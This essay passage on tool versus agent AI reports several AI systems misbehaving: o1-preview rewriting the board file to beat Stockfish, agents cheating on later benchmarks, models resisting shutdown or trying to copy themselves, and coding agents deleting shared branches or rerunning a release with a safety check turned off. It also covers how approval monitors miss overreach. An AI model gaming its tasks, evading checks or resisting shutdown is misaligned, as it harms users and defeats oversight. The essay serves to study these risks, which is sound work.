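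### What programmers still control

Separability now looks like two claims. The inspection claim is that programmers can read and limit the calculation that chooses an action. The execution claim is that they can decide whether the program shows the action to someone or carries it out. Both were plainly true of Rybka, so nobody had much reason to distinguish them.

The inspection claim is much weaker for these networks. Programmers still know exactly how much arithmetic one pass will take, which is a stricter limit than most search routines have, though in the Sokoban network it applied only to a single step. But they can't restrict the network to looking two moves ahead or make it ignore a certain line. Removing layers is a very crude substitute. When Sandmann and colleagues removed only the last of Leela's 15 layers, its rating in their tournament fell from 2268 to 1670. Researchers can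 recover part of what a search log would have recorded, but this takes months of specialised work and the result may not predict the network's choice.

The execution claim holds up well. Each of these networks outputs a move, and a few lines of ordinary code determine what happens to it, regardless of how well anyone understands the network's layers. DeepMind's researchers used such code to overrule their network when it was about to repeat a position, and the Sokoban researchers used it to discard moves while the network improved its plan.

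The lack of a separate search makes the network's report less useful. A policy network can list the alternatives Karnofsky wanted, with their probabilities, but it has no principal variation to show what would probably follow. A user could let the network play both sides, but its later moves may not match what it calculated when it chose the first one. In chess the user can analyze the position with Stockfish, but medicine and flood control have no equivalent engine.

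Leela's policy network has no obvious place for a Friendly utility function, just like the copied human brain that Karnofsky allowed as an exception, so his reply to the Singularity Institute still applies to it. But the reply was about whose research to fund, and it doesn't give users a better way to check an opaque planner's advice.

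## Language-model agents told to win at chess

Rybka, AlphaZero and Leela's policy network can each output only a chess move. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with the goal of winning at chess would do much more than move pieces. Early in 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, ran an experiment that was closer to the case he imagined than any chess engine had been. Palisade asked language models to beat Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer running the game.

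### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) at the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis in March 2008. He began the published paper (Omohundro, 2008) by asking what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He answered that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compared the robot to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

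*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. A robot can therefore try to stay on without anyone giving it a bad goal.

Suppose the robot wins 20 games a day and gets a point for each win. Its owner plans to switch it off for good tonight. If it spends today playing, it finishes with 20 points. If it spends today disabling the switch, it gets nothing today but 20 points on every later day, and has 40 by the end of the third day. The same reasoning favours getting more computing power or, as *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests, money for chess books and tutors.

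Rybka had none of the three things the robot needs for this calculation: a model of the world in which being switched off is a possible state, an action that can prevent that state, and a score that counts games it hasn't started yet.

Omohundro also argued that such a machine would end up with a consistent utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can waste a lot of money travelling in circles, and other people can exploit the inconsistency. He thought a program that could improve itself would look for weaknesses like this and remove them. The bishop patch would have given Deep Blue such a weakness, but Deep Blue couldn't examine its own design, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

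Omohundro mentioned one way the chess robot could go wrong without hurting anybody. If its goal is to increase an internal count of games won, it can add to the count without ever playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. Yudkowsky pointed out, when Karnofsky brought up AIXI, that this is much harder to do than to describe.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, so more computing power can't make it look for ways to win outside that space. Karnofsky raised a related objection in 2012 to Omohundro's paper, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Karnofsky replied that this definition assumes what he was disputing.

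Both objections are right about chess engines, but they don't apply to a system whose possible actions already include changing files on the computer running the game. By 2025, such systems were easy to build.

### Seven models against Stockfish

A language model produces text. Programmers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop where the model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. In Palisade's experiment, the agent used these commands to enter its chess moves, but they also gave it access to the files and programs that made up the game.

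The prompt included the sentence "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*. Stockfish was far stronger than the models, so none had a realistic chance of winning by ordinary play. The researchers gave each model a scratchpad to write in before it acted.

OpenAI's o1-preview tampered with the game in all of its first five runs. It was one of the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering.

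The main experiment ran from 10 January to 13 February 2025 and covered seven models. TIME reports that o1-preview tried to tamper in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, tried in 11% and never succeeded. The 11% may be a number of games mistaken for a percentage, since R1 seems to have tried in 11 of 74 games, or 15%. The count for o1-preview was 45 of 122. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers hinted at it. The other three models, o1, o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, did not try without a hint.

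Some agents tampered with the game's record of where the pieces stood, and others used a copy of Stockfish to choose their moves. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the position so much in its own favour that Stockfish resigned.

The figures are uncertain. Palisade left out some earlier tests, in which o1-preview had tampered more often, because the rate later dropped. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's safeguards in the meantime. He also thought the figure for R1 was probably too low, because heavy demand had made DeepSeek's service unreliable and the model got less time to think. His colleague Jeffrey Ladish called the figures approximate, since companies can change a model without telling anyone.

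### Was it cheating?

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom as saying that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and call it cheating when the model uses the moves available to it. Those moves included rewriting the board. On this view, the models did what the researchers asked, because the researchers asked for a win without specifying that it had to be legal. López adds that the case would have been different if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and the models had broken them anyway.

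Palisade published its full prompt and argued that the wording did little to nudge the model, according to BGR's *ChatGPT o1 Hacked A Chess Game To Cheat Against A Better Opponent*. But the researchers also thought that calling the engine "powerful" might have been enough to make o1-preview cheat. If so, the result depends a lot on the prompt.

Most people who ask for help winning at chess mean winning by playing chess, and they rarely think to say so. That makes Bergstrom's point less reassuring than he intended. If o1-preview misunderstood its task, its shortcut is a small real example of what Yudkowsky feared from his planner that overwrites people's music. The experiment doesn't show whether the model misunderstood what the researchers wanted or understood it and did something else.

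Later experiments tested some of these explanations on other tasks. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), Malmqvist had models play noughts and crosses against a program that never makes a mistake. The models most often changed the record of the board, and less often the rules or the opponent. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had not tampered with the chess game, was especially inclined to weaken its opponent. When told not to lose, models often just left the game.

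Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight new tests because they considered the chess game a single toy setting. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and a loose automatic check will accept an invented summary. Every leading model they tested took the unintended route at least sometimes in most of the tests.

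They also changed the instructions. Telling a model not to use the specific shortcut reduced the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The rate fell to nearly zero in the sales test but much less in the programming tests. Telling models what to do if a task was impossible helped a great deal in the missing-article task. Across all three impossible tasks, it helped models from OpenAI and xAI but not the others. So ambiguous instructions and impossible tasks explain part of this behaviour, and most of it in some tests.

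Their comparison of models before and after training matters more for the argument about planners. They compared four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair was the first after reasoning training, mainly by reinforcement learning. In all four pairs, the trained version exploited the tests more often, by 32% to 170%. This fits Ladish's explanation of the chess result, that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless".

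Britain's AI Security Institute came closer to the test that López wanted. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five sometimes used forbidden actions or other shortcuts, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. In the most alarming attempt, a model tried to get into the institute's own systems through an outside service during a task that the institute had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more, and the institute thought the details of training mattered at least as much as capability.

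The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, from September 2026, leaves a tempting shortcut in each task, such as a file with the answers. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) says the instructions don't expressly forbid using the shortcut, so Bergstrom could make the same objection. It would be harder to make about one run by Anthropic's Opus. After seven failed attempts to design a protein, the model found another agent's designs, wrote that it would be wrong to look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

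Some newer models cheat much less often. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives an updated CheatBench rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios on another benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan.

| Test in 2026 | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
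|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, July | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench, September | 48.2% (OpenAI's Astra) | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) |
| CheatBench, October | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | above 10% (several models) |

These rates aren't comparable across rows, because each test defines cheating differently and offers different temptations. None of the tests repeats Palisade's chess game, and even a perfect score at chess would now be little evidence that a model won't cheat at other work. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of the knowledge-work tasks, such as writing reports.

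### The engine and the agent at the same board

Palisade's experiment matched a chess engine, Stockfish, against a language-model agent, o1-preview. Stockfish was much better at chess, and it followed the rules throughout because it had no way to break them. When o1-preview altered the record of the board, Stockfish evaluated the new position as it would any other, because nothing in its input showed how the position had come about.

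The language model had access to several files, one of which held the chessboard. It had learned from a huge amount of text about computers as well as chess, and the loop let it use both kinds of knowledge. In 2012 a commenter imagined a chess program deleting the enemy queen from its internal board, and some of Palisade's agents did something very similar.

This is good evidence for Tallinn and Yudkowsky's claim that a general planner differs in kind from a chess engine. The language model was weaker at chess than the engine, but it was riskier because it knew about and could do a wider range of things. If Palisade had let it reply only with a legal move, it would have lost every game without doing any harm.

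The experiment is much weaker evidence for Omohundro's larger claim. No agent had to defend itself against a shutdown, and none had a reason to collect resources just to win one game. TIME mentions separate tests in which an OpenAI model, faced with deactivation, tried unsuccessfully to copy itself to another server. Those tests are closer to his chess robot example, but they did not involve chess.

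Fortune (2025) reports that the study's researchers didn't think a program that cheats at chess was about to take over the world, but they said nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI agents safe.

### Can a planner want anything?

Karnofsky called it a category error to say that a tool "wants" something. He knew of one attempt to argue otherwise, an older essay by Yudkowsky. It said that even a program that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what to learn and find good answers among a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and said it didn't explain why powerful software couldn't do all that and still run as a tool.

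Palisade's agents carried out their own commands, so they were agents by his definition and aren't a counterexample to his claim. But his remark raises the question of whether "o1-preview wanted to win" means anything more than "o1-preview did things that would make it win".

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He argues that for practical purposes wanting needn't mean more than this, and he makes no claim about feelings. He writes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

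Soares argues that long, difficult tasks in the real world keep producing surprises, so a plan made in advance will fail. A system that succeeds anyway must be good at getting round obstacles and returning to its target, and someone who tries to shut it down is then another obstacle. He adds that the target may not be the one its developers trained it for, just as people invented birth control even though evolution selected them for having descendants.

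He used chess as a partial example. He said an engine that wins however you move is reliably steering the game towards checkmate, as if it had that as a goal. A commenter objected that the engine does nothing if you flip the board over, swap the pieces or refuse to make its moves for it. The commenter argued that either chess engines want to win, and knowing that a program wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world, or they don't, and a program can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Someone replied that an engine wants to win only within the space where it operates, and that a model trained on everything people have written operates in a much bigger one.

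Another reply was closer to Karnofsky's position. If a system is good at working out which action would produce the most X, and just as good when asked about Y, its skill at planning doesn't show that it wants X. People can change what it pursues by changing the question, and arguments about dangerous AI depend on their being unable to do so. Soares's defenders answered that the complete system still pursues something, even when a person chooses what.

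The chess experiment bears on this, though nobody designed it to. The agents tried to win because the prompt told them to, and they would presumably have behaved differently if it had asked for an instructive game. That supports the reply about X and Y. But nobody asked for the tampering, so the researchers didn't control how the agents pursued the goal by choosing it for them.

One commenter tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that an AI could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. Others asked how anyone would measure "tool-like". One said that this was almost the whole disagreement and that a good definition would need several scientific advances. The commenter replied that people could settle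 the bet without a good definition, for example by polling researchers on how much the system seemed to want things.

A more precise suggestion was to ask whether a system has preferences about the world outside its own task, regardless of its instructions. A calculator has none, even if someone builds it into a machine that does. The answer therefore depends on what you count as the system. A language model by itself might count as a tool, while the same model running in a loop with a goal in its prompt does not. The same issue came up with Tallinn's master program. Much of the disagreement over whether these systems want anything seems to be about which part of the system people have in mind.

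*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that even "trying to win" is a bad description of an engine. After training, the engine gets no reward for a win. It doesn't protest when the opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't look for more games to win. Many possible goals would produce the same chess moves, and very few of them would look like a desire to win if the program could act outside the game. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could check them all, "not because they aren't pursuing goals", and added that they had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that a chess engine would become dangerous with enough optimisation.

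By this point the two sides agree about everything a chess engine will do. They disagree about whether to call this pursuing a goal, which for Stockfish is only a question of wording.

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the behavioural definition in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. Adler, in a review of the same title as the book, uses Stockfish to explain Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence about how things will end: you can predict that you will lose to the engine even though you can't predict its moves. That works for Stockfish because millions of games have shown what it steers towards, but nobody has a similar record for a superintelligent planner.

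*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, accepts that an AI determined to destroy humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Review Part 1* makes a similar complaint about the same chapter. According to the review, the chapter argues that route-planning software wants to reach the destination, which the review calls a sleight of hand.

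The other side of the argument now uses Karnofsky's favourite example. The description is fair by the book's definition, because a navigation app finds a new route every time the driver misses a turn. But if the driver enters a different destination, the app immediately drops the old one. Soares warns about planners that would respond to the driver's change of mind as they would to a missed turn, by finding another route to the old destination.

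## Language models as general planners

The loop that let o1-preview tamper with a chess game takes only a few lines of code, and most of today's AI agents run on some version of it. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. If someone asks for a holiday plan, the model writes one, and nothing else happens unless somebody acts on it. To turn the model into an agent, programmers put a small program around it:

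```
text = list_of_commands + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply is a command:
        result = run(reply)
        text = text + reply + result
    else:
        show(reply)
        stop
```

Each pass lengthens the text but leaves the model unchanged. Tallinn's master program, which repeatedly queried an oracle about what to send to the internet, had much the same structure.

### One trip, planned and booked

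Suppose someone in Leeds wants to spend Saturday night in Edinburgh for under £200. The program accepts two commands, one to search for trains and one to search for hotels. The model writes the train command and gets back a train out for £48 and a train home for £42. It then writes the hotel command and gets back a room for £95. Finally, it writes an ordinary answer that lists the trains and the hotel, with a total of £185. The program displays this answer and stops. The traveller can book everything, pick another hotel or decide not to go.

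Now the programmers add commands for booking trains and hotels, and give the program a card number. The searches lead to the same plan as before. This time the model writes a command to book the trains, and the railway's site confirms the booking. Then it writes a command to book the hotel, but the room has gone. The next cheapest room costs £130, which would bring the total to £220.

The programmers used the same model both times and changed only the list of commands. So the execution half of Karnofsky's separability holds for language models, as it did for chess networks.

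His two instructions don't cover a case like the missing room, because they have the program calculate an action once and then either report it or carry it out. In the loop, the model alternates between calculating and acting, and each new calculation depends on the result of the last action. If the plan had only been shown on the screen, the traveller would have found the hotel full and decided what to do. In the second version, the model has to decide whether to overspend, look further out of town, cancel the trains or ask.

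The first version isn't quite Karnofsky's tool either, because it searches for new data while it works, and he wanted the data to stay fixed. But without the searches, the model would have to make up a timetable from memory.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort systems like these by how much of the program the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides | On the Edinburgh trip |
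|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Writes an itinerary, which the program prints |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | Sends the request to the train search or the flight search |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Searches for trains on Saturday morning |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Searches, compares and books |
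| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes a program that watches fares and buys when they fall |

On this scale, the trip planner that only searches is a multi-step agent, although Karnofsky would still call it a tool because it ends with a report. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give up control, and that developers should not build the last level, where a model writes and runs code outside any limits set in advance.

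### Scoring the predictions in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Less than four weeks later, Ben West posted *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023) on two forums, asking who had been right in 2012. West contrasted Karnofsky's claim that tools should be the default picture of AGI with Yudkowsky's reply and Gwern's later essay.

JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems could do many more things than the tool camp had expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic". Addison would have expected such general ability to require agency. Addison reread Karnofsky and found that he had mainly argued that AI didn't have to be an agent, which fitted the chatbots of 2023 quite well.

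Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wasn't sure the chatbots were so passive, because they predict what people write, and people are agents. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade users not to have it shut down.

Another commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was ultimately winning the argument, because developers were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, had come out just over a week before West asked.

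Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought it was already clear that AI was heading towards the kind of agent the Singularity Institute had worried about, and that only coordination could prevent it. He said he would count himself very wrong if, in five years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't carry out long sequences of actions without a person or learn as they went, even though nobody had coordinated to hold agents back.

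One reader, RobertM, thought the distinction was confused. He argued that a system that makes better plans than people has to be aiming at something, and that connecting it to the outside world doesn't affect whether that aim is good. He added that users would connect it if its developers didn't.

Much of this disagreement was about which question to judge the predictions on. Karnofsky did well on what the first widely used general systems would be like, because they answered questions and then waited for more input. Gwern and Kokotajlo did better on what would happen next. Kokotajlo's five-year window runs until April 2028, but agents have been taking long series of actions for some time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message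 led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern gives two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. People mostly want results rather than advice on how to get them, and waiting for a person to approve each step slows everything down.

His second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose what to read, how long to calculate and which experiment to run will learn more from the same effort than one that uses whatever it is given. He adds a short proof that the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In those cases, the agent can just answer, as a tool would.

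The Edinburgh trip supports the second reason, since the model needed to search before it could give a useful answer. Booking the hotel, however, did nothing to improve the plan. Many of the actions on Gwern's list are as harmless as searching, such as deciding which part of an image to examine, and a developer could allow them while leaving purchases to a person. His argument about intelligence therefore counts much less against a tool that can look things up than against one with completely fixed data. For the rest of his case he needs the economic argument, which seems to me the stronger of the two.

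In a late 2021 comment, Gwern said he thought his essay had held up. He gave the example of military drones, where promises that a person would authorise every attack had already weakened. He now put more emphasis on GPT-3, which could imitate agents even though its developers had trained it only to predict text. He wrote that agency was "the default, and difficult to keep from leaking into any system" of interesting ability, and compared it to security holes, which programmers create without meaning to.

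A model trained on text can write what an agent would write, including a sensible next command for almost any goal, whether or not its developers wanted that. Someone still has to write the line of code that runs the command, but this is so easy that releasing a model without it hardly slows anyone down.

### The arguments of 2012 against the models of 2026

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky listed understanding what the user wants among the parts of a general planner that nobody knew how to build. Language models now understand what users want well enough that people rarely comment on it.

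A commenter on West's question made the point with an example that people at MIRI had used in 2017. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. The commenter thought a robot running on a language model would just fill the cauldron, and would stop if asked. If the story were a good guide, GPT-4 should already have failed in many stupidly literal ways, and mostly it hadn't. Someone else explained that training on an enormous amount of human writing had taught the model what people mean by their words. No programmer had to write down that people dislike floods, or that they value the music collections in Yudkowsky's example.

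An agent that works out what a user wants can still do something the user hasn't allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes mistakes from the company's own log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it deleted branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. When a safety check blocked a software release, an agent tried again with the check turned off.

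Anthropic calls the most common pattern overeager behaviour, in which the agent identifies the user's goal but does more to reach it than the user would have approved. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice at the time. These failures are milder than the ones Yudkowsky imagined, and they have a different cause. For example, the agent that turned off the check had the right goal, which was to release the software.

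Yudkowsky was right that a general planner wouldn't grow out of route software. Nobody built one by adding more kinds of planning to Google Maps, and when Google wanted Maps to handle open-ended requests, it added a language model. But Yudkowsky also expected that programmers would have to solve problems about thinking itself, and Karnofsky expected them to work out how people make predictions and copy the method. Developers instead trained large networks on text and then on tasks, without understanding very well how the networks work.

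His claim that a planner good enough to outdo humanity must do original computer science did not hold for the Rubik's Cube, where a simple learned solver was enough. But general models can now do such research. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, other software tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method of 1969. People chose the problem and decided how to score the programs.

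That division of labour is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. The system reported a method, which people could check before relying on it. Tallinn had feared that an oracle might cause side effects while working on a hard problem in computer science, but here the output was just an algorithm. So people can use a system as a tool even when it does original research, although this is the sort of problem where experts can check the answer.

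In 2012 a commenter worried that part of a planner's calculation might be code that no person had seen. This is now ordinary because language models write code. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words between user messages, besides reading files and running commands, and few people can have read all of that text.

People can now trust an answer in mathematics without following it. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first translated the problems by hand into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof also wrote its solutions in Lean, so people could know they were correct without understanding them.

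When Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue "Why?", he assumed that people who couldn't follow an explanation would have to take the answer on trust. But Lean can check a proof that people can't follow. Its checker is a fixed program with no model of its reader, like the fixed printer Karnofsky wanted for plans, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. People still need to confirm that the theorem means what they think it means, but its statement is far shorter than the proof.

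This works only where someone can state exactly what counts as a right answer. Yudkowsky's other example, the protein that is supposed to cure cancer, has no equivalent of Lean. A computer could check a proof that the protein folds correctly in some mathematical model of chemistry, but a doctor would still want a clinical trial.

### Approving the plan

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the user's files and writes a plan but changes nothing until the user approves. Other companies' coding agents offer something similar. This is very nearly Karnofsky's tool mode, but the same product can also act as an agent, and the user can switch between the two.

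By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still supervised the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but they didn't interrupt the other 91% of turns, and the data can't show whether anyone was watching those.

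Anthropic reports that people who keep the prompts switched on accept 93% of them, and says that users tire of clicking and stop paying close attention. The 93% figure doesn't prove inattention by itself, because most commands are harmless and a very careful reader might accept just as many. We would need to know how often people refuse the dangerous ones, and nobody has published that.

Anthropic responded to the fatigue by having a second model approve actions. In this "auto mode", some routine actions go straight through, and the second model examines the rest. It sees the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to be able to persuade it to make a bad decision. This is a practical response to the old worry about reports chosen for their effect on the reader, which in this case is another model.

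In tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of these, it detected the danger but treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than having no checks but does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

Anthropic had a model classify the decisions in the larger set of sessions and found that users still made about 70% of those about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This division suits having the user approve a plan in advance. But the accidents in the company's log mostly came from decisions about how to do the work. For example, "clean up old branches" was a good plan, and the damage came from how the agent carried it out.

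Human review also becomes less common as tasks get more complex. Among other companies' agents that run on Claude, some kind of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. In a sample of nearly a million actions, 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

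All these figures come from one company, a model did much of the classifying, and none of the data are from after April 2026. Nearly half of the actions in the sample from other companies were in software engineering, where users can often undo a mistake by going back to an earlier version. Watching an agent and interrupting it works reasonably well under those conditions, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends payments.

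The tool setting exists and is easy to provide, but people use it less as they get used to the agent. Karnofsky expected control to pass to machines only after they had proved safe. Users do seem to extend trust gradually, but they base it on their own run of good results, mostly on work where errors do little harm. They also get better results in return. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

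The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. That is true, and plan mode is an example. A developer who wants the setting to protect people would probably have to make it hard to turn off for dangerous actions, and would then be competing with products that let users turn it off easily.

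### Bengio's Scientist AI

Some researchers would rather build AI without agency than try to restrain agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Scientists could use the system for research, and companies could use it to check what their agents are about to do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

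The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. The Predictor is roughly the prediction function from Karnofsky's sketch, without the loop that looks for the best action. Tallinn had called that function a rug with all the problems swept under it, and in much of its work, LawZero tries to explain how to build it safely.

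Ordinary language models learn to continue whatever people have written, including lies and threats. One measure LawZero proposes is to label nearly all training text as something somebody said, and keep a separate form for facts such as measurements and proved theorems. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor should learn that they write it, and look for the best explanation of why.

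The other measure is never to reward the Predictor in training for the effects of its answers. A system can learn to make its own predictions come true only if training rewards it for doing so. LawZero compares this danger to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure it does.

Even an honest answer can do harm, so additional software would screen the Predictor's answers before the user sees them. Suppose someone asks whether a certain recipe will produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The software checks how likely serious harm is if the user sees that number and if the user sees nothing. If seeing the number raises the risk too much, the software withholds it. In principle, the same check would catch the 2012 example of the patient whose despair makes a false prediction come true, since harm is much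 more likely with the message than without it.

This goes further than Karnofsky's proposal, which hardly touched on training. LawZero also has a mathematical result that bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. The result depends on assumptions about training that LawZero acknowledges still need testing in practice.

Critics have questioned whether predicting and acting are as distinct as Bengio claims. The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. A commenter replied that a classifier trained to rate chess moves would become a player once somebody labelled its outputs "moves". DeepMind's chess transformer, which learned only to predict Stockfish's scores, became a very strong player in much this way.

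Another commenter answered that the training still matters. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly become a powerful agent, while one trained only to answer accurately is much less likely to. The critic largely accepted this, but doubted that the safeguards would hold for a superhuman system. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the simpler problem that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an agent to do it.

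The main objection is commercial and comes from Gwern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio conceded that the world is demanding and building agents. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the criticism that an oracle is too easy to convert into an agent. A user can ask how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the action most likely to succeed.

Bengio now intends to do this himself. His agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A powerful search for high-scoring actions could find ones the Predictor misjudges, much as people find wordings that get round a chatbot's rules. He hopes to prevent this by having the Predictor also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. He accepts that somebody who wanted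 a dangerous AI could remove the safeguards.

Even if the design is sound, it may come too late. Wiblin reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio thinks the design could reuse most of the methods and data behind current models, and that companies haven't tried it because they are too busy competing to change their approach.
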